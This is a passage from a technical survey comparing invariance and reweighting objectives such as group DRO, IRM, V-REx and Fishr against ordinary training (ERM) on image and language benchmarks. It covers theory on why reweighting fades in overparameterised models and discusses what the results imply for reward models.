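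| Dataset | Standard: ERM | Standard: group DRO | Strong L2: ERM | Strong L2: group DRO | Early stopping: ERM | Early stopping: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | – | – | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the standard setting, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. It led by 17 points on Waterbirds, however, so the methods can still differ when both fit the training data perfectly. With strong regularisation, neither method could fit every example, and the objective determined which examples each got wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong L2 penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the training data was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, so only early stopping worked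 on MultiNLI.

Some of the gaps in the table are large because regularisation made ERM worse. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over L2 penalties and stopping times for each method. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. These gains required group labels in the validation data, because the stopping time was chosen by worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds validation set had balanced backgrounds, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning on a skewed set might be harder.

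Much of the gain on images came from giving the groups equal weight. A baseline that sampled all groups at the same rate reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, less than ERM, so group DRO's adaptive weights mattered more there. Adjusting for group size also raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under the strong L2 penalty, from 84.6% to 90.5%.

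Regularisation cannot make up for groups that miss the shortcut, such as the two training environments of Colored MNIST. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that giving such a group more weight can weaken one spurious correlation while strengthening another. But rough groups can be good enough. When Sagawa and colleagues defined the CelebA groups using lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender, group DRO with the strong L2 penalty still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups.

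### Where reweighting leads in the end

Giving some examples more weight changes a simple model because it can't fit every example and has to trade errors on some against errors on others. A network that can fit them all doesn't face this trade-off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected its predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of test images it classified as dogs. The result was similar when they flipped 5% of the training labels, which the network could memorise.

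Changing the weight of examples from one class had no lasting effect on the predictions, but removing examples did. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this fading effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more features than training examples. Each step of gradient descent is

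$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels. Training that reaches zero error must therefore end there, and the weights $q_i$ affect only the route.

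The same reasoning applies to V-REx and IRMv1 in the same linear setting. Both depend on the parameters only through the predictions on the training inputs, so their gradients are also combinations of those inputs.

The Bradley-Terry loss is logistic. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, larger score differences always lower the loss, so it has no finite minimum. For linear models with logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameters converges to the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest score difference as large as possible for parameters of a given size. The proof requires linearly independent inputs and example weights that converge to positive values. The solution is the same for all such weights, including the equal weights used in ERM.

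For very wide networks trained with squared loss, they prove that predictions under any such reweighting converge to those of ERM as the width grows. If an L2 penalty is weak enough that the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from ERM's by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. With an L2 strength of 0.1, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a strength of 10, the three methods no longer reached the same parameters, and the training loss stayed above zero.

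More data or a better pretrained starting point can get around the theorem, because the solution depends on the training inputs and the initial parameters. Changing the loss is another option. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) analyses losses that fall polynomially instead of exponentially as the lead $z$ of the correct label grows. Suppose two training examples share no features and one has eight times the weight of the other. With logistic loss, the heavier example's lead exceeds the other's by about $\ln 8\approx2.1$, which becomes negligible as both leads grow. With a loss of $1/z$, the heavier example's lead stays about $8^{1/3}=2$ times as large, so the weights have a permanent effect. Zhai and colleagues also point to logit adjustment, which changes the model's outputs inside the loss to require larger margins for small groups. Multiplying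 the outputs by a group-specific factor changes the final solution, but adding a constant changes only the path to it.

The theorems describe linear models and extremely wide networks after very long training. Real networks can behave differently, as group DRO's lead on Waterbirds shows. Byrd and Lipton also found that weighting the training examples still had some effect on a residual network after 1,000 epochs if the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it. The ResNet50 used on Waterbirds has batch normalisation too, but that cannot fully explain group DRO's lead, because the same network showed no difference on CelebA.

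### How strong the penalty should be

If regularisation keeps the training loss above zero, the invariance penalty still affects training, and its strength determines which features the model keeps using. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. In their analysis, the model's reliance on a feature corresponds to the magnetism, and the penalty strength corresponds to the temperature.

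They start with a model that multiplies a feature by two trainable numbers, $w$ in the representation and $\theta$ in the classifier, so that its total weight on the feature is $\beta=w\theta$. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$\frac{m}{2}\beta^2-a\beta+\frac{\mu}{2}\big(w^2+\theta^2\big)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\big(\lambda_2w^2+\lambda_4\beta^2\big).$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $m$ is the curvature of the prediction loss, $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments, and $\mu$ is the strength of the ordinary L2 penalty. A quadratic invariance penalty has strength $\lambda_2$ and acts on $w^2$. A quartic one has strength $\lambda_4$ and acts on $\beta^2=w^2\theta^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

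$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Increasing $\lambda_2$ lowers the numerator to zero at a finite strength, whereas increasing $\lambda_4$ only enlarges the denominator, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. When the weight is near zero, the benefit of using the feature is proportional to $w\theta$, and a penalty proportional to $w^2\theta^2$ is too small to cancel it.

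For example, suppose $m=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, a shortcut has $a=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$, and a stable feature has $a=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.05$. The stable feature's small $\gamma$ allows for some variation between environments from sampling noise.

| Penalty strength | Quadratic: shortcut | Quadratic: stable | Quartic: shortcut | Quartic: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
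| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The quadratic penalty removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature at any strength from 3 up to 32. Wang, He and Cui call this range a selective-retention window. It exists only if the shortcut disappears at a lower strength than the stable feature does, which here requires the stable feature's $\gamma$ to be below 0.53.

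Penalties that match average features across environments, including MMD with a linear kernel, are quadratic in this sense. Fishr and the covariance-only version of CORAL are quartic. V-REx is quartic when a model that uses no features has the same loss in every environment. A reward model that scores all responses equally meets this condition, since its Bradley-Terry loss is always $\ln 2$. The condition may fail later, once the model has learned a stable feature that predicts choices better in some environments than in others. IRMv1 also starts with a quartic term, but its higher-order terms can cause sudden drops at large penalty strengths. Group DRO on environments can leave a fixed amount of the shortcut in place.

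With limited data, an invariance penalty can also penalize the stable feature, because random differences between samples make that feature look as if it varies between environments. In a synthetic test with 256 examples per environment, a mean-matching penalty of strength 100 added an average of 2.86 to the stable feature's L2 penalty strength of 0.2. With 8,192 examples per environment, it added only 0.05.

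The formula is exact only for the two-number model. For other objectives, it holds approximately when the weight on the feature is small. Wang, He and Cui tested the predictions on such models, on networks with one to three hidden layers of 32 units, and on handwritten digits with a network of two 390-unit layers. They did not test large pretrained models, language models or reward models.

In the digit experiment, a bright mark in the corner of the image predicted the correct label in training but the opposite label at test. The experiment measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image labelled 1 scores higher than one labelled 0. Because 25% of the labels were flipped, a perfect digit classifier would score 0.75.

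| Training images | Method | Penalty strength | Reliance on the mark (ERM = 1) | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digits in every environment | ERM | – | 1 | 0.215 |
| Same digits in every environment | Mean matching | 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.734 |
| Same digits in every environment | V-REx | 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.735 |
| Different digits | ERM | – | 1 | 0.217 |
| Different digits | V-REx | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.545 |
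| Different digits | Fishr | 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.543 |

When every environment contained the same digits, several methods removed nearly all reliance on the mark and still recognised the digits well. When each environment contained different digits, which is closer to real data, the penalties began to damage digit recognition before fully removing the mark's influence. The useful penalty strengths also differed between methods by factors of a thousand or more, so a good setting for one method is a poor guide to the right setting for another.

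### Fine-tuning for one or two epochs

Developers often fine-tune large pretrained models for only one or two epochs, which usually leaves the training loss well above zero. During the first epoch, the loss on each comparison is calculated before the model has trained on it, so differences between the environments' losses cannot come from memorising those comparisons, and the penalties still respond to shortcuts. Disagreement among annotators also keeps the loss above zero. If the best possible model can predict 64% of choices and is equally uncertain about every pair, its Bradley-Terry loss is 0.65, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score.

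The closest experimental evidence comes from BERT. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases, and with the most extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. On MultiNLI, group DRO beat ERM by 12 points after three epochs, which also suggests that reweighting matters in short runs. But BERT is much smaller than current reward models, and both tasks were classification.

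Short training alone does not remove shortcuts. Early stopping left ERM's worst-group accuracy almost unchanged on MultiNLI and made it much worse on the two image datasets. A short run also gives the penalty less time to take effect. Arjovsky and colleagues waited until epoch 190 before raising the IRM penalty on Colored MNIST. The Landau formula describes where training settles, and one epoch may not be enough to get there. Developers would have to schedule the penalty in steps instead of epochs and tune it for the planned length of the run.

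One epoch over the whole dataset can also include many passes over a small group. If training draws equally from the six MultiNLI groups, it uses each example in the smallest group about 23 times per epoch. The network could then memorise that group while the average loss is still high.

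## Do these objectives beat ordinary training on image benchmarks?

These objectives usually don't beat ordinary training (ERM) if researchers tune ERM as carefully as the alternatives and choose all settings without using test data. The exceptions are benchmarks built around a strong shortcut. On Colored MNIST, IRM and V-REx clearly beat ERM when researchers use test data to choose their settings. On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO clearly beats ERM when every training image has a group label, but simpler methods that use the same labels achieve most of the same gain.

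### DomainBed

By 2020, many papers on domain generalization (predicting well in a domain absent from the training data) had reported improvements over ERM. The results were hard to compare because the papers used different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, built a common test suite called DomainBed and described it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

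DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial, and the other five contain real pictures. PACS, for example, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Terra Incognita's domains are the locations of wildlife cameras.

For each dataset, DomainBed holds out one domain, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the held-out domain. It repeats this for every domain and averages the results. It tries 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the penalty strength) for each method, and runs the whole search three times. On real pictures, all methods fine-tune the same pretrained network, a ResNet-50.

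The table shows some of the accuracies that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found when they chose hyperparameters using only the training domains.

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 85.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 83.5% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
| V-REx | 51.8% | 84.9% | 46.4% | 33.6% | 65.6% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 84.4% | 43.2% | 33.3% | 64.8% |
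| CORAL | 51.5% | 86.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 67.5% |

None of the tested methods beat ERM by more than a point on average. CORAL came closest, while IRM, V-REx and group DRO did slightly worse than ERM, mainly because they scored about seven points lower on DomainNet, the largest dataset. Group DRO used the domains as its groups because DomainBed has no labels for spurious cues.

### Choosing settings without test data

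Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. They compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on it.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains on all but one of the training domains and measures accuracy on the one left out. After doing this for each training domain, it picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all of them.
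- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled data from the test domain. DomainBed allows one look per draw of hyperparameters, at the end of training, so researchers can't also use the test domain to decide when to stop.

A developer who has no labelled data from deployment can use only the first two. The third shows what a method could achieve if someone happened to choose good settings.

The model-selection rule had a large effect on Colored MNIST results. DomainBed holds out each of the dataset's three environments in turn for testing. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in the first environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, where the correlation is reversed. When either of the first two is held out, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so even ERM learns shape and reaches about 72% accuracy. The colour shortcut does harm only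 when the third environment is held out. In that case, ERM and IRM both scored about 10% with training-domain validation. With test-domain validation, ERM reached about 29% and IRM about 58%.

Training-domain validation fails here because the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. A model that follows colour gets 85% of them right, while the best model that follows shape gets 75%. This method therefore rules out any penalty strong enough to work.

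Cross-validation can't solve the problem either when only two training environments are available. Leaving one out means training on the other alone, and V-REx's penalty is then always zero because a single loss has no variance. Colour is also the better cue in both environments, so validating on either one favours models that rely on colour.

This difference also appears with methods other than IRM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports results under two validation rules for its own method, which looks for updates that suit every training domain. With one choice of learning rate, the method's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 65.2% under test-domain validation and 51.7% under training-domain validation. On PACS it was 87.6% and 82.8%. For many methods, switching the validation rule therefore changes accuracy more than switching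 between the method and ERM.

### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) designed *WILDS* around shifts that occur in real applications. They included a dataset only if a model trained with ERM did clearly worse on new domains than on its training domains. On Camelyon17, for example, an ERM-trained model correctly classified 93% of tissue images from the training hospitals, but only 70% from a new hospital.

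WILDS also differs in model selection, because most of its datasets have a separate validation set from domains that appear in neither the training nor the test data. With iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, for example, researchers train on 243 camera locations, choose settings on a second set of locations and test on a third. Developers can realistically do the same if they can hold back a few domains.

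The researchers compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO, again using domains as the groups. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Dataset and test domains | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: new cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17: new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| RxRx1: new batches of cell images | Accuracy | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
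| FMoW: later satellite images | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| PovertyMap: new countries | Worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

(Macro F1 is an average over species that gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. The PovertyMap groups are urban and rural areas.)

CORAL's small gain on iWildCam was the only improvement over ERM. The differences on Camelyon17 are weak evidence about the methods, because results there varied by six to eight points between runs of the same method. IRM scored too far below ERM on iWildCam and RxRx1 for such variation to explain the gap. Both datasets have many classes, and some classes have few images in each domain. In iWildCam, the mix of species also differs between cameras, so the domains differ in much more than the strength of a shortcut.

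### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often list the same methods next to a new one, but not all of these numbers come from new experiments. For example, Do and colleagues give DomainBed averages under test-domain validation of 68.7% for ERM, 68.2% for V-REx and 70.8% for Fishr, the gradient-variance penalty. Their ERM and V-REx rows match the 2020 results to the decimal on all seven datasets, and their Fishr row matches the one that Ramé and colleagues published. They almost certainly copied these rows, so the rows do not independently confirm the earlier results.

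Fishr beat ERM by 2.1 points on average, but 1.6 of those points came from Colored MNIST, where it led by 11 points. V-REx gained 9 points on Colored MNIST but lost 11 on DomainNet.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 85.5% for Fishr, with training-domain validation. Fishr's advantage looks less clear when these figures are compared with the original ones. The last two columns are averages over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet.

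| Method | PACS: original result | PACS: Nguyen and colleagues | Four datasets: original result | Four datasets: Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 83.8% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 81.1% | 57.3% | 52.2% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.1% |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 85.5% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

Fishr and ERM had the same accuracy on PACS in the original results. Nguyen and colleagues describe their baselines as "reported or reproduced" without saying which are which. Their Fishr averages equal the published ones on three of the four datasets, while their ERM result on PACS is 1.7 points below the published one. If they copied the Fishr results and reran ERM, the gap between the two methods may come from differences in setup. CORAL beat ERM on all four datasets in 2020 but did worse than ERM on all four in Nguyen and colleagues' results, so differences of one or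 two points are not reliable evidence for or against these objectives. IRM did worse than ERM on average in both sets of results.

In a more controlled test, Nguyen and colleagues also trained the same mixture-of-experts network (a network that sends each input to specialised sub-networks) on PACS with different penalties. It reached 89.1% without alignment between domains and 87.1% with a penalty that matched the features of each class across all domains. Their own method, which matches only some combinations of domains and classes and also regularises how the network assigns inputs, reached 90.9%.

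They then varied the penalty strength on one split of PACS. Accuracy on the new domain was 89.2% without the penalty, 91.7% at a strength of 0.01, and 84.1% at a strength of 1. At a strength of 10, the features hardly differed between domains, as intended, but accuracy fell to 16.1%, about what guessing among seven classes would give.

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) ran ERM, IRM and V-REx themselves in the same setup. They froze a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only a small network on top, so that differences in accuracy would come from the objective.

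| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 73.6% |
| Office-Home | 56.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% |

The penalties gave no consistent gain, even though Behnam and Wang tuned the penalty strength using accuracy on the test domain, which should have helped. Their own method, which uses the data to estimate which kind of invariance to impose, beat ordinary training (ERM) by two to four points on these datasets.

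That advantage did not appear in their one test with a fully fine-tuned network. With photographs as the held-out domain of PACS, ERM reached 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and their method 95.0%. The pretrained network had already learned from a large collection of photographs, so there was little room for improvement. The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning would also remove the advantage on sketches, where accuracy was much lower.

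A much larger comparison uses video, sound, text and machine vibrations instead of still images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. They gave every method the same data splits and number of hyperparameter trials, and chose settings using validation data from the training domains. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, and no method was best everywhere.

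Some of the gains over ERM are more marginal than others. The best method beat ERM by one point in sentiment analysis (66.6% against 65.6%) and by eight points in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound (78.2% against 69.9%). But on the motor task, a model trained on the target domain reached 99.9%.

The comparison did not include IRM, V-REx or group DRO. The closest method it did include was JAT, a form of adversarial matching. In all ten comparisons with several training domains, JAT's mean accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than ERM's. This is better evidence for adversarial matching than the 2020 results, because Dong and colleagues reran both methods and did not use the test domain to choose settings. But JAT is only one of eight methods, and it was designed for data that combines several kinds of input.

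### Benchmarks with a known shortcut

The objectives do best on data where a cue strongly predicts the label in training but not at test time. Colored MNIST is the clearest case for IRM and V-REx. In the 2020 DomainBed results with test-domain validation, IRM averaged 67.7% accuracy on it and V-REx averaged 67.0%, compared with 57.8% for ERM. With suitable settings, both penalties can therefore stop a model from relying on a shortcut that it would learn under ERM.

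Behnam and Wang did not reproduce this gain. On the reversed environment, they report 27.2% for ERM, 21.3% for IRM and 24.3% for V-REx, with standard deviations of 11 to 13 points over five runs. They tried penalty strengths between 0.5 and 5. If that range also applied to IRM and V-REx, it was probably too low, since both penalties needed a strength of at least 18.6 in the two-cue version of the problem. The gain is easy to miss in a benchmark because it requires a strong penalty and a carefully timed schedule.

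The best evidence for group DRO still comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who found that, with suitable regularisation, it improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. These gains are far larger than any difference between methods on DomainBed's real images.

It is less clear how well group DRO works with very few examples of the smaller groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on two versions each of four datasets, using 800 training images per dataset with only eight from each minority group. They also tested it on a small medical dataset with larger groups. In every case they first trained a ResNet-18 with ERM and then applied group DRO to that model, whereas researchers normally use group DRO from the start.

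| Dataset (version) | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares (symmetric) | 1.8% | 50.3% |
| Synthetic squares (asymmetric) | 12.0% | 58.8% |
| CelebA, smiling (symmetric) | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| CelebA, smiling (asymmetric) | 1.0% | 42.7% |
| CelebA, blond hair (symmetric) | 38.2% | 39.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair (asymmetric) | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Camelyon17 (symmetric) | 9.2% | 53.9% |
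| Camelyon17 (asymmetric) | 42.1% | 75.6% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% |

(In the symmetric versions, the shortcut predicts both classes, so there are two minority groups. In the asymmetric versions there is one.)

Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group in eight of the nine cases, often by a lot. But on blond hair it gained only one or two points, compared with the 41 that Sagawa and colleagues found with 1,387 blond men in the training data. The comparison somewhat favours group DRO, because Delzer and Bender selected the ERM models by overall validation accuracy and the group DRO models by average accuracy over the groups.

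Model selection was a problem here too. Outside the follicle dataset, the validation sets had only two images from each minority group, so a single image changed a group's accuracy by 50 points. In some cases, group DRO did better with noisy, automatically generated group labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the unreliable model selection.

### Balanced sampling and last-layer retraining

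Group labels are useful even without group DRO. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021), by Badr Youbi Idrissi, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, tests the simplest ways of using them. Subsampling randomly discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest, while reweighting keeps every image but draws from all groups equally often. Both methods train with the ordinary loss.

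They tuned hyperparameters for every method and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy on the test data was approximately as follows:

| Method | Group labels used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80% | 86% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 84% | 88% |
| Subsampling | Yes | 86% | 89% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87% | 87% |

Subsampling recovered about six of the seven points that group DRO gained on CelebA and did slightly better than group DRO on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, it used only four groups of 56 images, less than 5% of the training set.

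ERM's worst-group accuracy was far higher than in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, where it was 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter most for choosing a model and less for training it. If a research team tunes group DRO on worst-group accuracy but tunes ERM less thoroughly, it will therefore attribute part of the benefit of tuning to the objective.

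In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson trained a network with ERM on the original, unbalanced data, froze everything except the final linear layer, and fitted a new final layer to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to 93% on Waterbirds and from about 47% to 88% on CelebA. Group DRO's published results are 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

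In these cases, then, ERM had already learned the stable features, and the shortcut did harm mainly because the final layer gave it too much weight. Retraining only the final layer could not have helped so much if the earlier layers had not encoded the birds' shape.

The balanced images came from the validation set, so the network could not have memorised them. When Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced images from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was only about 81% on CelebA but still 90% on Waterbirds.

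Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining with no held-out data and usually only eight images per group. Worst-group accuracy averaged 36% over their nine cases, compared with 22% for ERM and 48% for group DRO. Last-layer retraining is therefore a good substitute for group DRO when developers have at least a modest set of labelled, held-out examples, but not when they must reuse a few training examples.

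These controls need labels for the spurious cue, whereas IRM and V-REx need only environment labels, so the controls are not direct substitutes. But anyone with labelled test-domain data for tuning a penalty could also use it to retrain the last layer. IRM's best results on Colored MNIST depend on such data, so comparing IRM with ERM alone may overstate how useful the penalty is in practice.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

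Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many of these benchmarks contain no shift on which relying on a shortcut would hurt performance. If they are right, ERM's success on those benchmarks does not show that it learned stable features, or that the alternatives failed to.

In Colored MNIST, for example, if colour agreed with the label in 80% of the test images instead of 10%, a model that follows colour would be right 80% of the time, and one that follows shape at most 75%. ERM would then score higher by using the shortcut than a method that removed it. Following shape is more accurate only if colour's agreement with the label falls below 75%, so even a considerable weakening of the correlation may not be enough.

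Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift between training and test data exposes reliance on spurious features. If the shift makes those features harmful enough, models that use them to gain accuracy on the training distribution should lose accuracy on the test distribution. The researchers then train many models on popular benchmarks and find that, on most benchmarks, the two accuracies rise together instead, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations, and they identify a few that are better suited.

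The benchmarks are arguably still useful to developers. WILDS uses data from real hospitals, cameras and countries, and if shortcuts rarely reverse between such domains, a method that protects against reversals will rarely help. It can also make results worse. IRM scored seven points lower than ordinary training on DomainNet and half as high on iWildCam. Those losses matter even if the datasets contain no harmful shortcut, because developers seldom know in advance what kind of shift they will face.

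Even the results on suitable benchmarks do not fully support these objectives. Colored MNIST contains a harmful shift, but IRM's advantage there disappears when researchers tune it without test data. Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA is more robust, but it depends on group labels, and balanced sampling with the same labels does almost as well.

However, the objection is right that similar scores on PACS or DomainNet are only weak evidence about whether IRM or V-REx can remove a harmful shortcut. They are good evidence about whether these methods reduce accuracy when there is no such shortcut. The difference matters more for reward models than for most image classifiers, because optimising a policy against a reward model can cause a harmful distribution shift.

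## Do they beat ordinary training on language benchmarks?

Invariance objectives have seldom beaten ordinary training (ERM) by much when researchers split text by natural source, such as who wrote it. IRM does win, sometimes by more than 50 points, when researchers know the shortcut, build training environments in which its strength differs, and reverse it in the test data. Language results bear more directly on reward models than image results, because most reward models are language models with a new final layer. However, the models in these tests are small by current standards, and the largest gains come from experiments that trained only the final layer.

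### Toxic comments and product reviews

*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark on which IRM did badly with wildlife photographs, also includes text datasets. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. Its score is its accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by the label and by which of eight identities (such as Muslim or female) the comment mentions. In Amazon, a model predicts how many stars a reviewer gave, and its score is its accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, so it does better for 90% of reviewers. Py150 tests code completion.

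| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Amazon | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Py150 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

All three methods beat ERM on CivilComments, but most of the gain came from resampling. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic comments, a minority of the data, as often as non-toxic ones and kept the ordinary loss, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Their versions of IRM and CORAL also sampled equally from four groups, defined by toxicity and by whether the comment mentions Black people. Equal sampling from those groups with no penalty gave 66.2%, so the IRM penalty added 0.1 points and the CORAL penalty subtracted 0.6. Group DRO scored 0.8 points higher than equal sampling by toxicity alone, but that difference is smaller than the variation between Group DRO runs.

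The penalties also suit these groups poorly, because each group contains only one label. The best classifier for a toxic group labels every comment toxic, while the best one for a non-toxic group labels every comment non-toxic. A useful representation can therefore satisfy IRM's condition in both groups only if it separates toxic from non-toxic comments perfectly. CORAL pushes the model to represent toxic and non-toxic comments similarly. Unsurprisingly, the search over penalty strengths picked the lowest available value for both methods.

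On Amazon, each environment is one reviewer, and the test reviewers are new. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that ERM's accuracy on new reviewers averaged 71.9% but was only 53.3% at the tenth percentile. The tenth percentile for reviewers in the training data was 57.3%, so the reviewers being new explains only a small part of the problem. Some reviewers may give four stars to a text that others would give three. If so, preferences differ between environments, and no invariant model can predict both kinds of reviewer well. Liu and colleagues also point out that group DRO prepares a model for the reviewer it predicts worst in training, who may not resemble the one it predicts worst at test. They suggest giving extra weight to several poorly predicted reviewers.

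Group DRO gained 11 points on MultiNLI, where each group was a combination of label and shortcut. It can be useless with less suitable groups, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows. Put in terms of toxicity, suppose the groups are two websites, and half the comments on each mention a certain religion. On one site, all the comments that mention it are toxic, and so are half of the others. On the other site, half the comments that mention it are toxic, and none of the others are. A mention raises the share of toxic comments by 50 points on both sites, so group DRO can't change that gap by reweighting the sites. Zhou and colleagues also reweight examples within groups, and report significant gains over ERM and group DRO on language inference and toxicity detection.

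An algorithm can also infer the environments from the data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021) searches for the data split most informative for an invariance method, and reports significantly better worst-group accuracy than ERM on CivilComments. But label balancing alone adds 13 points on that benchmark, so ERM is too weak a baseline to show how much the inferred environments contributed.

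### Natural language inference

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Yana Dranker, He He and Yonatan Belinkov gave IRM more favourable conditions by building environments around known shortcuts. They used natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). Besides the link between negation words and contradiction, the public datasets contain a word-overlap shortcut, because hypotheses that repeat the premise's words often follow from it.

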